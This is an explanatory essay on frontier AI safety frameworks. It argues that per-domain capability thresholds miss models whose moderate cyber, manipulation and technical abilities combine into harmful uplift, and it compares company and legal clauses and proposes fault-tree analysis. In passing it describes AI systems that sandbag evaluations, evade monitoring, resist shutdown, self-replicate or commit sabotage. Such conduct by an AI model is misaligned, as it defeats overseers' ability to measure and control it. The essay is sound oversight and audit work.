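# Joint thresholds for AI capabilities that are dangerous only in combination

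## Why a model can pass every separate test and still be dangerous

A joint criterion for AI capabilities is a threshold based on two or more of an AI model's abilities combined, which a model can reach without being dangerously good at any one of them. AI developers today mostly set a separate limit for each risk area, such as help with cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. A joint criterion would supplement those limits, because a model might stay under every one of them and still give somebody enough help across several areas to cause a harm that no single ability would have made possible.

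### Frameworks, domains and thresholds

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, publish their limits in frontier safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) as methods for identifying and managing large-scale risks to public safety and national security. They cover only severe and possibly irreversible risks and leave ordinary product problems to other policies. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to publish their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025 the research organisation METR counted twelve, nine of them with capability thresholds, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that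 describes their thresholds, and under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities.

A domain is a risk area that a developer assesses separately. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and machine-learning research combined with misalignment, the risk that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

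Within a domain, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it says a model needs extra safeguards or assessment. Many thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much the model raises an actor's chance of success compared with the tools available without it. For example, a model reaches Google DeepMind's CBRN threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biology and chemistry is based on uplift to a novice with a basic technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021.

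Developers derive the level from a threat model, an account of who might use a model to cause a catastrophe and how. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts can work back from a catastrophe to the points where AI would help, or forward from a model's abilities to their misuse, and good practice combines the two. The resulting scenarios specify the attacker's tasks, the model capabilities that would help with them, and any other tools the attacker would need. Google DeepMind defines the threshold as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths.

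When a model crosses a threshold, its developer must act. Under Google DeepMind's rules for misuse, the company protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft and adds measures such as safety training, monitoring and account moderation. It also writes a safety case, an assessable argument that the risk is now acceptable, and an internal governance body must agree before general release. Version 3.1 of the rules added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". Reaching one triggers a lighter version of the same process.

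### The rule for a model that crosses nothing

All this applies after a model crosses a threshold. The case where a model crosses none gets less attention, although a release decision depends on it just as much. Google DeepMind addresses this case explicitly in section 1.3.5 of the framework. If the assessment finds that a model has reached none of the levels, critical or tracked, the company deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to significant or severe risk scenarios.

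Google DeepMind looks for the main paths to severe harm, works out the least a model would need for each, and uses those minimum requirements as its thresholds. A model below all of the thresholds therefore lacks what each path requires, so it cannot contribute much to any of them. This argument is sound if the thresholds really do include the minimum for every path.

Suppose a group of people wants to cause a disaster at an industrial plant. They need a way into the plant's computer systems, the unwitting cooperation of an employee, and enough technical understanding to turn access into damage. They can't manage any of this themselves, but they have a model that is modestly good at all of it. The model can do routine cyber work but fails against well-defended targets. It can write plausible messages and hold a conversation, but it can't change people's beliefs in the systematic way that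 the manipulation threshold describes. It is about as useful as a good student on the science. Evaluators would correctly report that each ability is sub-threshold, meaning below the capability threshold for its own domain.

The group, however, uses the abilities together. The plant's defences would defeat the model's cyber skills alone, but a deceived employee lets the group bypass some of them. The group would have to understand the process to use the employee's access, and the model can explain enough of it. How good the model has to be at one stage therefore depends on what the group can get at the others. An evaluator who tests cyber ability against a hardened target, without a deceived employee, accurately measures how the model does on a harder problem than the one the group faces.

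Testing each domain separately relies on an unstated premise that any model able to contribute substantially to severe harm will have reached at least one threshold. This holds for paths to harm that stay within one domain, but it can fail for a path that crosses several, where the minimum is a combination of moderate abilities that no single-domain threshold describes. Google DeepMind's definition still applies to such a path, since a "minimal set of capabilities" can include capabilities from three domains. The problem arises when a developer assigns every set to one domain and tests for it there.

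A defender of the current approach could reasonably reply that a threshold worded in terms of outcomes already covers combinations, because it doesn't matter which ability supplied the help. If a model's ability to deceive makes a chemical attack more likely to succeed, that is uplift for a chemical attack, and a CBRN threshold worded this way covers it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google DeepMind words its cyber threshold in terms of outcomes, as additional expected harm, while OpenAI words its own in terms of what the model can do.

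I think this is partly right, and it means that the gap is narrower under outcome wording than under skill wording.

Developers still have to test for what the wording covers, though. The developer chooses the reference scenarios and builds the evaluations, and if no stage of the CBRN evaluations depends on deception or intrusion, the results will not show uplift from those abilities. Some harms also do not clearly belong to one category. The disaster at the plant could count as a cyberattack, a chemical incident or a case of manipulation, and three teams could each reasonably leave it to the other two.

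Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has separate chapters on CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, each with its own threat models, threshold assessment and conclusion. Separate chapters make a dangerous combination easier to miss, but they do not prove that anyone missed one, since a CBRN threat model can include a stage of deception.

Lower thresholds help only somewhat, because a model can stay below the tracked levels too, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework has no tracked levels for cyber or manipulation. The line between the tiers is also not very clear. In the post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI complains that the company never explains what separates significant from severe CBRN harm in practice.

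The plant example shows only that we can't conclude a model's risk is acceptable just because it crosses no threshold. It gives no evidence about how often models like this one occur, and the group might still fail at a stage where the model doesn't help. The risk may well be acceptable, but the developer needs a better reason for saying so.

### Three problems that look similar

People often confuse this problem with others that need different remedies, such as hidden capabilities, where a model is above a threshold but the tests fail to reveal it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recognises a CBRN evaluation, deliberately underperforms, and helps a terrorist after release. Weak testing can also miss a capability without any deception by the model. Developers respond by testing harder, for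 instance by giving the model better tools and more computing time, and by setting alert thresholds a little below the real ones. These measures would not help in the plant example, because even perfect measurement would return the same three sub-threshold results.

A developer can also fail to list a dangerous capability. METR's survey lists manipulation among the risks covered by Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, but not among those covered by OpenAI or Anthropic. The natural remedy is to add a domain, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers look for unknown or emerging risks with this in mind. Adding a domain would not help in the plant example, where every relevant ability is already on the list. The two problems compound, because a developer that never measures manipulation has no result to combine with its cyber score.

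Several models can also be dangerous together. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for the growth in total risk when many models each add an amount too small to cross any threshold. This can happen when developers judge each new model only against what is already available. Models can also cooperate directly, and Raman and colleagues cite a finding that a coalition of open-source models outperformed single fine-tuned ones on various tasks. Assessing these dangers requires looking beyond the individual model, whereas a joint criterion addresses combinations of abilities within a single model.

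### Who has stated the problem

In May 2023, some months before the first company framework, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, including cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and long-horizon planning, and predicted that the riskiest scenarios would combine several of them. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its "capability profile" would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming the model is misused or misaligned. This rule applies to the whole profile, whereas the later thresholds mostly apply to one domain.

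Shevlane and colleagues also observed that a user can sometimes supply a missing ability, or get it from hired workers or other AI systems. A simple checklist therefore understates the problem, since the model needs only the abilities its user lacks. However, they don't address a model that falls below every separate threshold. They write of *dangerous* capabilities in combination, which could mean a model that is already above the threshold in several domains, and separate thresholds would flag that model anyway. They left the question of which combinations matter most to further research.

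By February 2025, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had formally recommended that developers and governments evaluate "capability interactions" as well as interactions between models. However, the passage that develops this advice is mostly about several models working together, and their proposed thresholds again treat each category separately. They address combined capabilities more directly when they note that one company framework, apparently OpenAI's from 2023, acknowledges the risk from interacting capabilities but leaves it out when setting thresholds. They also advise developers to investigate even small gains in ability as a possible sign of other hazards.

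The plainest statement is in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a conceptual study of how AI could contribute to civilisational catastrophe. It says that "several moderate abilities may support effective action when combined within a suitable workflow", and concludes that assessors should examine both individual capabilities and how they interact in the deployed system. The study offers no experiment in support, and it discusses systems that act with some independence, whereas the group at the plant is a case of human misuse. Unlike the earlier statements, it mentions the workflow. Whether moderate abilities combine depends partly on the tools and permissions around the model, so two products built on the same model, with identical scores in every domain, could carry different risks.

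## Finding the gap in an existing framework

An auditor can look for this gap using only a framework's published text. The auditor first lists every capability threshold and rewrites each one as a logical condition. For example, a paragraph about helping novices make biological weapons becomes "biology ≥ B", where B is the level of ability the paragraph describes. The auditor then marks the combinations of moderate levels that satisfy none of the conditions. Finally, the auditor searches the framework for joint clauses, which are conditions that mention two or more abilities together, because these may cover some of the marked combinations.

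A typical framework covering three domains sets its threshold as "biology ≥ B or cyber ≥ C or manipulation ≥ M". The developer's rules treat all models that meet none of these conditions alike, so a model just short of all three limits faces the same rules as one that can hardly do anything.

As an invented example, suppose evaluators grade each of the three abilities low, moderate or high, where high means the model has reached the threshold. Of the 27 possible combinations, 19 contain at least one high grade, so the framework covers them. The other eight lie inside the box: one is low throughout, three have a single moderate grade, and four have two or three moderate grades. The auditor marks the last four. (With four abilities, there would be eleven to mark.) A marked combination is only a candidate for closer study, since there may be no harm pathway (a sequence of stages leading to a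 particular harm) that needs that mix of abilities.

### The current texts

Companies revise their frameworks often, so the auditor has to check the version first. OpenAI released version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond the current document, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. But the contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still list version 2's three categories. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's framework reached version 3.1 in April.

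The table gives the lowest threshold that each company sets in each domain.

| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making and deploying potentially catastrophic weapons | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources that creates a material risk of "significant" harm |
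| Cyberattack | Removal of bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably hardened targets | None | Uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| Manipulation | None | None | Systematic and substantial change in people's beliefs and behaviour, adding expected harm at severe scale (exploratory) |
| AI research | The equivalent of a mid-career engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher | Replacement of the whole research staff, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |
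| Loss of control | Research categories only | Joint clause | Joint clause |

The group at the industrial plant relied on moderate cyber ability, moderate manipulation and some technical knowledge. If we generously count the technical knowledge under chemical weapons, Google DeepMind has a threshold for all three abilities, OpenAI for two and Anthropic for one. The model in the example meets none of these thresholds. An auditor would therefore mark its combination in every framework, although only Google DeepMind's has enough thresholds to describe it fully.

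OpenAI's criteria for choosing its categories make the gap hard to close within the framework. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, with thresholds and regular testing, only if it meets five criteria. One requires a causal pathway to severe harm "in the capability area", and another requires a plausible threat model "within the capability area". Either would be hard to meet for a capability that does serious damage only in combination with others. OpenAI also keeps a separate list of Research Categories, which may include capabilities that merely contribute to severe harm, but it sets no High or Critical thresholds for them.

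In the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories. These ratings could have supported a joint rule, but a model's overall rating was its highest rating in any one category, so four mediums produced the same result as one medium and three lows. In version 2, OpenAI removed the terms "low" and "medium" on the grounds that these levels had played no operational part in its work. The framework therefore no longer has a term for the moderate abilities that a joint criterion would cover.

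OpenAI has since described lower levels again, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It wrote this document to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and describes it as an application of the *Preparedness Framework* to specific legal duties. The document has three tiers each for cyber, CBRN and loss of control. For cyber and for biology and chemistry, Tiers 2 and 3 mostly repeat the wording of the High and Critical thresholds, so Tier 1 contains everything below High. In cyber, Tier 1 covers both a model that offers no more than public resources and one that gives "material technical assistance" to active operations. Only the second would be of much use to the group at the plant, so somebody writing a joint criterion could start from these tiers but would have to divide Tier 1.

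### Where there is no threshold to be below

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a threshold for persuasion. Its Critical level was content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest (thezvi, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). The 2025 revision removed the category, and Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it would deal with the rest through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. thezvi agreed that society has to respond too but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

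OpenAI's argument is irrelevant to the plant example even if it is correct. Persuasion alone may well never kill thousands of people. The employee's unwitting cooperation matters because of what the group can do with it afterwards, and a test of whether persuasion is severe by itself can't measure that.

Anthropic's framework has a different gap because the company dropped cyber as a category when it rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. Earlier versions had listed cyber operations for investigation without setting a formal threshold. Google DeepMind does have a manipulation threshold, but it labels the threshold exploratory, describes the research as nascent and warns that the level may change substantially.

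An empty cell in the table means that the framework sets no threshold for that domain, so "sub-threshold" is undefined there. "The model crossed no threshold" is then true of every possible model in that domain. Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, even an extremely manipulative system would cross no threshold if it was weak enough at every capability they list.

A developer that sets no threshold for an ability also has less reason to measure it before release, and a joint criterion needs that measurement. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation among the risks in its governance framework but gives it no tiers, because the company thinks monitoring after deployment may suit the risk better than testing beforehand. Monitoring could be reasonable for influence campaigns, which it can reveal while they are under way. It helps less with a pathway in which the model writes a few convincing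 messages to one person.

Anyone writing a joint criterion therefore has to supply a reference level wherever the framework lacks one. Google DeepMind's manipulation level is the obvious candidate, but it is far above what is needed to fool an employee, so most useful deception would measure as a modest fraction of it. For cyber, an auditor of Anthropic's policy could borrow either of the other companies' thresholds. Anthropic may also assess cyber risk without a threshold for it, since the policy treats its listed threat models as the minimum that the company's regular Risk Reports cover.

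### The joint clauses

All three companies have clauses that mention several abilities at once. Such a clause is a joint criterion only if a model can meet it without reaching the threshold for any single ability, which isn't possible with the clauses in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

The main clause on combined capabilities in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns Long-range Autonomy, a Research Category for models that can carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a human directing them. If such a model also has High or Critical capability in any Tracked Category, the listed response is to require a safeguards report on misalignment. As a logical condition, this is "autonomy and (biology ≥ High or cyber ≥ High or self-improvement ≥ High)". Only a model that has already crossed a threshold in a Tracked Category can meet this condition, so the clause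 adds a requirement for some of those models but doesn't cover any model that is below High in all three categories. The framework uses the same construction for Undermining Safeguards, a category for abilities such as deceiving or colluding with oversight systems.

The cyber row of OpenAI's main table also has a joint phrase: high cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could let a model escape the company's monitoring. The phrase appears in the column that explains the risk. A separate column lists the safeguards, which include protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, points out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards of this kind. The layout makes it hard to tell whether a model must be autonomous before these safeguards apply, and OpenAI and a critic later disagreed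 about this in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's entry for Autonomous Replication and Adaptation shows how keeping categories separate can open a gap. It covers models that can survive, copy themselves, resist shutdown and acquire resources, but only "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories", presumably to avoid counting the same ability twice. If a model could keep itself running only with the help of some moderate hacking, the replication entry, read literally, would exclude it for using a tracked capability, and its hacking would be too limited to reach the cyber threshold.

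Anthropic's clause comes much closer to a joint criterion. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. A model can meet this clause without being near Anthropic's thresholds for weapons or automated research. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic describes the systems' capabilities and behaviour and how it monitors them. It recommends that any developer in this position make a strong argument that sabotage won't happen.

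Two of Anthropic's conditions, reliance and access, depend on how a company uses the model. The same model could therefore meet the clause at an AI company that lets it train its successors, but not elsewhere. This is sensible for sabotage, and it lets the developer take the system out of the clause by reducing its access instead of changing the model. The clause's weakness is that Anthropic doesn't define "moderate". The requirement that the combination make sabotage plausible limits what the word can mean, so the reader has to infer the level of ability from that outcome.

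Google DeepMind combines stealth with situational awareness in one of its Tracked Capability Levels. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. This wording puts the burden of proof on the developer, because doubt is enough for a model to reach the level. The response is fairly mild. The company periodically assesses the remaining risk, including in high-risk uses within Google, and adds safeguards if an assessment finds that risk unacceptable.

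The loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's governance framework have a similar structure. At Tier 2, a model does sustained, complex work about as well as an expert and can also reliably evade detection, including by systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory too.

### Whether anything covers combined misuse

All the clauses that a sub-threshold model can meet concern a model that acts against the people in charge of it. None covers a person who combines several of a model's moderate abilities to cause harm.

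A likely reason is that a model escaping control has no human accomplice, so an analyst imagining the scenario has to give it every ability the plan requires. The model must notice an opportunity, act on its own and avoid detection, which makes a combination of abilities the natural way to describe the threat. An analyst imagining misuse starts with a person who wants a particular kind of weapon or attack, and names the category after it.

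OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy comes closest to addressing combined misuse, in a parenthesis that includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed". This counts deception as part of a cyberattack. But the definition applies only when no human directs the model, so it doesn't cover the group at the plant, which directs the model throughout.

Thresholds for a whole pathway also offer some protection, as long as the developer tests for the deception. Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons extends to obtaining and deploying them, and OpenAI says its biological evaluations cover five stages, from the first idea to release. Acquisition, for example, might well involve deceiving someone, but it is unclear from OpenAI's description whether the tests include that.

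Finally, a developer can use its judgement. Anthropic has no rule that a model below every threshold is acceptably safe. Its Risk Reports must assess each threat and the overall risk, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. The overall assessment is the natural place to consider combinations, but the policy doesn't mention them or give a method for making that assessment. The rules for outside review could make combinations easier to miss, because Anthropic may divide a report among reviewers by subject, and version 3.4 of the policy requires only that at least one reviewer evaluate each part. An expert on biology and an expert on sabotage could each approve their own chapter without anyone examining how the two kinds of capability combine.

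OpenAI's procedure leaves less room. Its Safety Advisory Group, the committee of company leaders that reviews test results, considers all the available evidence, but uses it to decide whether the model has reached a given threshold. If the automated tests stay below their warning levels, the group may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action. This is close to Google DeepMind's rule that a model's risk is acceptable if it crosses no threshold.

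### What the EU Code and the American laws add

The EU's Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Signatories set tiers for each risk separately, then must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The requirement to judge overall risk gives an auditor some grounds for asking about combinations, but the signatory chooses how to get from separate tiers to an overall verdict. In its document for this purpose, OpenAI reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category" and adds safety margins. Even if the margins lower the effective limit in each category, OpenAI is still reviewing one category at a time.

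California's SB 53 might partly close the gap because it defines catastrophe partly by size, which doesn't depend on which abilities contributed. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A disaster at an industrial plant could easily be that large.

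However, the incident must also involve the model giving expert-level assistance with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. The group at the plant gets the help of a good student rather than an expert, the model obeys its users, and people supervise it at every stage. Their attack would meet the definition's size requirement, but the model's part in it would probably not match any of the listed behaviors.

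The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar structure, with a higher figure of 100 deaths or serious injuries. It also covered weapons that a model had "materially enabled", without requiring expert-level help. That wording better supports a joint reading, since several moderate contributions could together enable a weapon. But for other harms, the model had to act without meaningful human intervention, which again excludes the plant. The governor signed the act in December 2025 with an agreement to amend it to follow California's law more closely.

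The legal definitions are still useful for writing a joint criterion because they set a size of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* focuses on the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas the company's governance framework uses California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A combined attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under California's threshold but too small for the *Preparedness Framework*. Anyone writing a joint criterion has to specify which scale it uses, and the lower one will include many more pathways.

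### Where the gap matters now

The strongest models now cross at least one threshold, so a rule for models that cross none does not apply to them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cyber and High for biology and chemistry. Of the two, only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement.

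The gap does affect weaker models, of which there are many more. OpenAI applies its framework to deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't already address. A model well short of every threshold might therefore not be assessed unless the framework covers it for another reason, such as counting as a frontier model. OpenAI also ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a smaller or modified version of a model that stayed below High, unless there is reason to think the new version is significantly more capable. Both rules make sense if each danger comes from a single ability.

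The stakes are higher when a developer publishes a model's weights. Google DeepMind notes that release can let people remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded. If the model crosses no threshold, the nearly irreversible decision to release it may rest entirely on separate results for each capability.

Even the leading models remain below some thresholds. GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, is High but not Critical in biology, and OpenAI treats the two levels very differently. It requires safeguards before it deploys a model at High. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development and must halt further development until it has specified them. A joint criterion could apply between the two tiers, for instance to a model whose Critical cyber ability makes its High biological ability more dangerous than the biology rating suggests. Nothing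 in the ratings shows that Sol is such a model, but the framework has no condition that would detect one.

Crossing a threshold in one domain also doesn't mean that the developer has dealt with the others, because the safeguards that follow are specific to the risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards meant to stop malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. The group at the plant would ask for more ordinary help. They have already deceived an employee, so their target is no longer fully hardened, and the message that deceived the employee need not have looked like a cyberattack. Some of their requests might still trigger Astra's filters, since OpenAI refuses a broader range of cyber help to accounts it considers high-risk. But OpenAI designed these safeguards around the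 attack described in the cyber threshold, and a combined attack can succeed with requests that fall well short of it.

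## Tracing which capabilities a harm needs together

An analyst can find out whether any harm needs one of the marked combinations by starting from the harm and working backwards to the abilities it requires. Safety engineers have long done this with fault trees, which are diagrams of the events that together cause an accident.

### How a fault tree works

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes fault tree analysis as reasoning backward from an undesired event, called the top event. The analyst asks what could directly cause it, then asks the same about each cause, stopping at basic events that need no further breakdown. Gates connect each event to the ones below it. At an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the lower ones do, as when every stage of an attack has to succeed. At an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough, as when an attacker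 could reach the same goal by several routes. In the handbook's first example, system D fails if part A fails and either B or C also fails.

Engineers then look for minimal cut sets, which IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* defines as the smallest combinations of basic events sufficient to cause the top event. NASA's example has two, A with B and A with C. B and C together don't make the system fail, because A still works. The same logic applies to a tree about misuse, but "minimal sufficient set" is a better name there because the basic events are things attackers achieve rather than parts that break.

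Here is an invented tree for the attack on the industrial plant, with the stages left abstract:

- Serious damage at the plant (AND gate)
  - U: enough understanding of the process to turn access into damage
  - Access to the plant's systems (OR gate)
    - H: high cyber skill, enough to defeat the defences unaided
    - A way in with inside help (AND gate)
      - L: limited cyber skill, enough once some of the defences are out of the way
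      - D: deception good enough to win an employee's unwitting cooperation

The damage requires U and (H or (L and D)). This expands to (U and H) or (U and L and D), so there are two minimal sufficient sets. A model that supplies U and H has high cyber ability, and an ordinary cyber threshold should catch it. A model that supplies U, L and D has three moderate abilities and might cross no threshold. A joint criterion for this harm would have to cover the second set.

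Cyber skill appears twice in the tree because each event in a fault tree either happens or doesn't, while abilities come in degrees. The analyst therefore has to state how much ability each stage requires and under what circumstances. If the tree had a single entry for "cyber skill", defined as the level needed against intact defences, the second set would disappear.

NASA cautions that a tree covers only the faults that lead to its own top event, and only those the analyst considers realistic. Each harm therefore needs its own tree, and any route that nobody thought of will be missing. Some basic events may have nothing to do with AI, such as having enough money or obtaining a physical material. If the attackers can't manage one of these and no model can do it for them, any route that requires it will fail, however capable the model is.

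### Complements and substitutes

Two capabilities are complements if the harm needs both, and substitutes if either is enough. In a tree, complements are under the same AND gate and substitutes are under the same OR gate.

Only complements produce the full problem of a model that is below every threshold and still dangerous. Suppose that a different group already understands the process, and could get into the plant either by deceiving an employee or by breaking through a badly defended connection. If the model is good enough at one of these, that ability opens the route by itself, and the developer can catch it by setting that domain's threshold at the level the route requires. If the model isn't good enough at either, being nearly good enough at both doesn't get the group in. (Two poor routes do give the group two chances, which matters once the analyst attaches probabilities to the stages.)

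When capabilities are complements, the developer can't solve the problem by adjusting one threshold. A cyber threshold low enough to catch L would flag every model with limited cyber skill, including those that can't deceive anyone or explain how the plant works.

However, the same two abilities can be both complements and substitutes. Deception complements limited cyber skill because the group needs both to get in, but it also substitutes for the extra cyber skill that would take the group from L to H. The analyst therefore has to ask how particular levels of cyber skill and manipulation relate for a particular harm, rather than whether the two are complements in general.

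### What the attackers already have

Since attackers can supply some of what the tree requires themselves, the set that the model has to supply varies a great deal from one group to another. For the plant, three invented groups might look like this:

| Attackers | What they already have | What they need from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Professional intruders | High cyber skill | U |
| A former engineer at the plant | Understanding of the process and a trusting ex-colleague | L |
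| Novices | None of the abilities in the tree | U, L and D, or U and H |

The skilled groups each lack one thing and need only a moderate amount of it to complete their plan. A joint criterion that required all three abilities would miss a model that could help only these groups. A lower threshold in a single domain would address this, as would a threat model that includes skilled attackers. The full joint problem concerns people who lack several things at once.

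Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described such people, North Korean workers who used its Claude models to get remote jobs at technology companies by fraud and then to keep them. Earlier workers in such schemes had needed extensive technical training, but these appeared unable to do basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without AI. Someone who can do only one of these things will struggle to keep such a job, so for these workers the two abilities were complements. A trained programmer with poor English would have needed AI only for communication. Anthropic inferred what the workers couldn't do from what they asked for, which is suggestive but not a test. No developer would think of either ability as dangerous.

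Outside help, including other models, can also supply a stage. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe by itself. A stage supplied from outside stays in the tree, but the model under assessment no longer has to provide it.

The set of capabilities that a harm requires from a model can shrink as outside tools become available, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes publicly available software that coordinates AI agents through the steps of a cyberattack, and several of the groups in its case studies used it. An analyst who in 2024 listed the ability to organise a long intrusion among the things a novice needs from a model might now have to remove it. The analysis should state its date and the outside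 tools it assumes.

### The removal test

The analyst can check whether every ability in a candidate set belongs there by removing one at a time and asking whether the same attackers could still cause the harm. If they could, the set doesn't need that ability. This test follows from the definition of a minimal cut set in PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, a page of documentation for reliability software, under which removing any one event from the set leaves it insufficient.

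Suppose an analyst thinks the novices need four things from the model: process understanding, limited cyber skill, deception and long-range autonomy. Without process understanding, they get in but can't do serious damage. Without cyber skill, they can't make use of the employee's cooperation. Without deception, they face the full defences, which their limited skill can't defeat. Without autonomy, they can still direct the model step by step, as they already planned to. Autonomy therefore doesn't belong in the set, and a criterion that required it would miss models that can do everything these attackers need. Similarly, Anthropic found that a human had directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions in its 2026 account.

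The test can mislead an analyst who holds the attackers' plan fixed. If the model can't deceive the employee, the group might bribe somebody instead. Where bribery is realistic, the tree needs a branch for it, and deception isn't essential for attackers with money.

Substitutes cause a different error. Suppose the model could deceive the employee either in writing or in a live phone call, and the developer tests the two abilities separately. Removing either one leaves the group with the other, so the test would strike out both, even though the group needs at least one. To avoid this, the analyst should apply the test to one minimal set at a time, or count the two abilities as one.

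NASA's handbook also explains how to turn a fault tree into its logical opposite, a success tree, which gives the conditions that guarantee the top event won't happen. For the plant, it is enough to deny the attackers U, or to deny them both H and at least one of L and D. So a developer whose model met a joint criterion wouldn't have to suppress all three moderate abilities. If the model reliably refused to explain how to turn access into damage, and the group couldn't learn this elsewhere, both sets would be incomplete.

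### Proposals for assessing AI in this way

Fault trees are part of probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear and aerospace industries rely on. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a procedure for AI systems, with a spreadsheet workbook to guide the assessor. The procedure divides a system into "aspects", which include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular domains, and its affordances (the tools, permissions and connections around it).

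Their procedure examines combinations mainly in pairs. For each pair of aspects, the assessor asks whether the two together open a new path to harm, amplify an existing risk or change its character. The assessor records the answers in a matrix. For each meaningful interaction, the assessor then writes a new scenario with its own estimates of severity and likelihood.

Larger combinations are harder to trace because there are so many of them. A hypothetical system with 20 aspects has 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend finding the larger groups from a catalogue of known and imagined threats instead of going through every possibility. Their example combines advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system. They say that these together enable attack planning that no subset would allow, which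 makes the combination a minimal sufficient set, although they use a different name for it.

The plant example shows why assessing abilities in pairs isn't enough. An assessor who considers cyber and manipulation together would notice that deception helps an intruder, and might record a somewhat higher risk of intrusion. But the physical damage also requires the third ability. Working backwards from the damage would reveal that requirement, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend fault trees for this, alongside reasoning forwards from what the system can do.

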